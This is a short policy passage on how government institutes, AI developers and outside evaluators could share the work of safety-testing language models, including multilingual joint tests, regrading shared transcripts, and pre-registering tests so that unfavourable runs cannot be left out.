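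Government institutes can share the work of testing as well as their records. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* describes a joint exercise, led by Singapore, in which members of an international network of these institutes tested five harm categories in ten languages. No single institute is likely to have staff who speak all ten languages and know what counts as harmful in each place. But the exercise covered only two models, and joint tests take time to organise, so they suit questions about method better than final-week checks before a release.

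Developers and outsiders could also divide the work by what each does best. A developer can run standard benchmarks on an unreleased model at little extra cost, while an outsider has no product to protect and may know more about a particular language or group of users. If the developer shared its full transcripts, an outsider could check the grading without paying to rerun the tests. If the developer's grader was wrong on 5% of all the transcripts, regrading 59 chosen at random would give a 95% chance of finding at least one mistake. The outsider could then spend the rest of its budget on harms the developer hadn't tested.

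Under that arrangement, the developer decides what to share and could leave out the runs that went badly. An outsider who regrades transcripts can't detect a missing one, so the developer would have to register its tests in advance or let the outsider see its logs. The two sides also need to agree on a list of harm categories and who tests each one, or each may assume the other is testing a category that neither has chosen.
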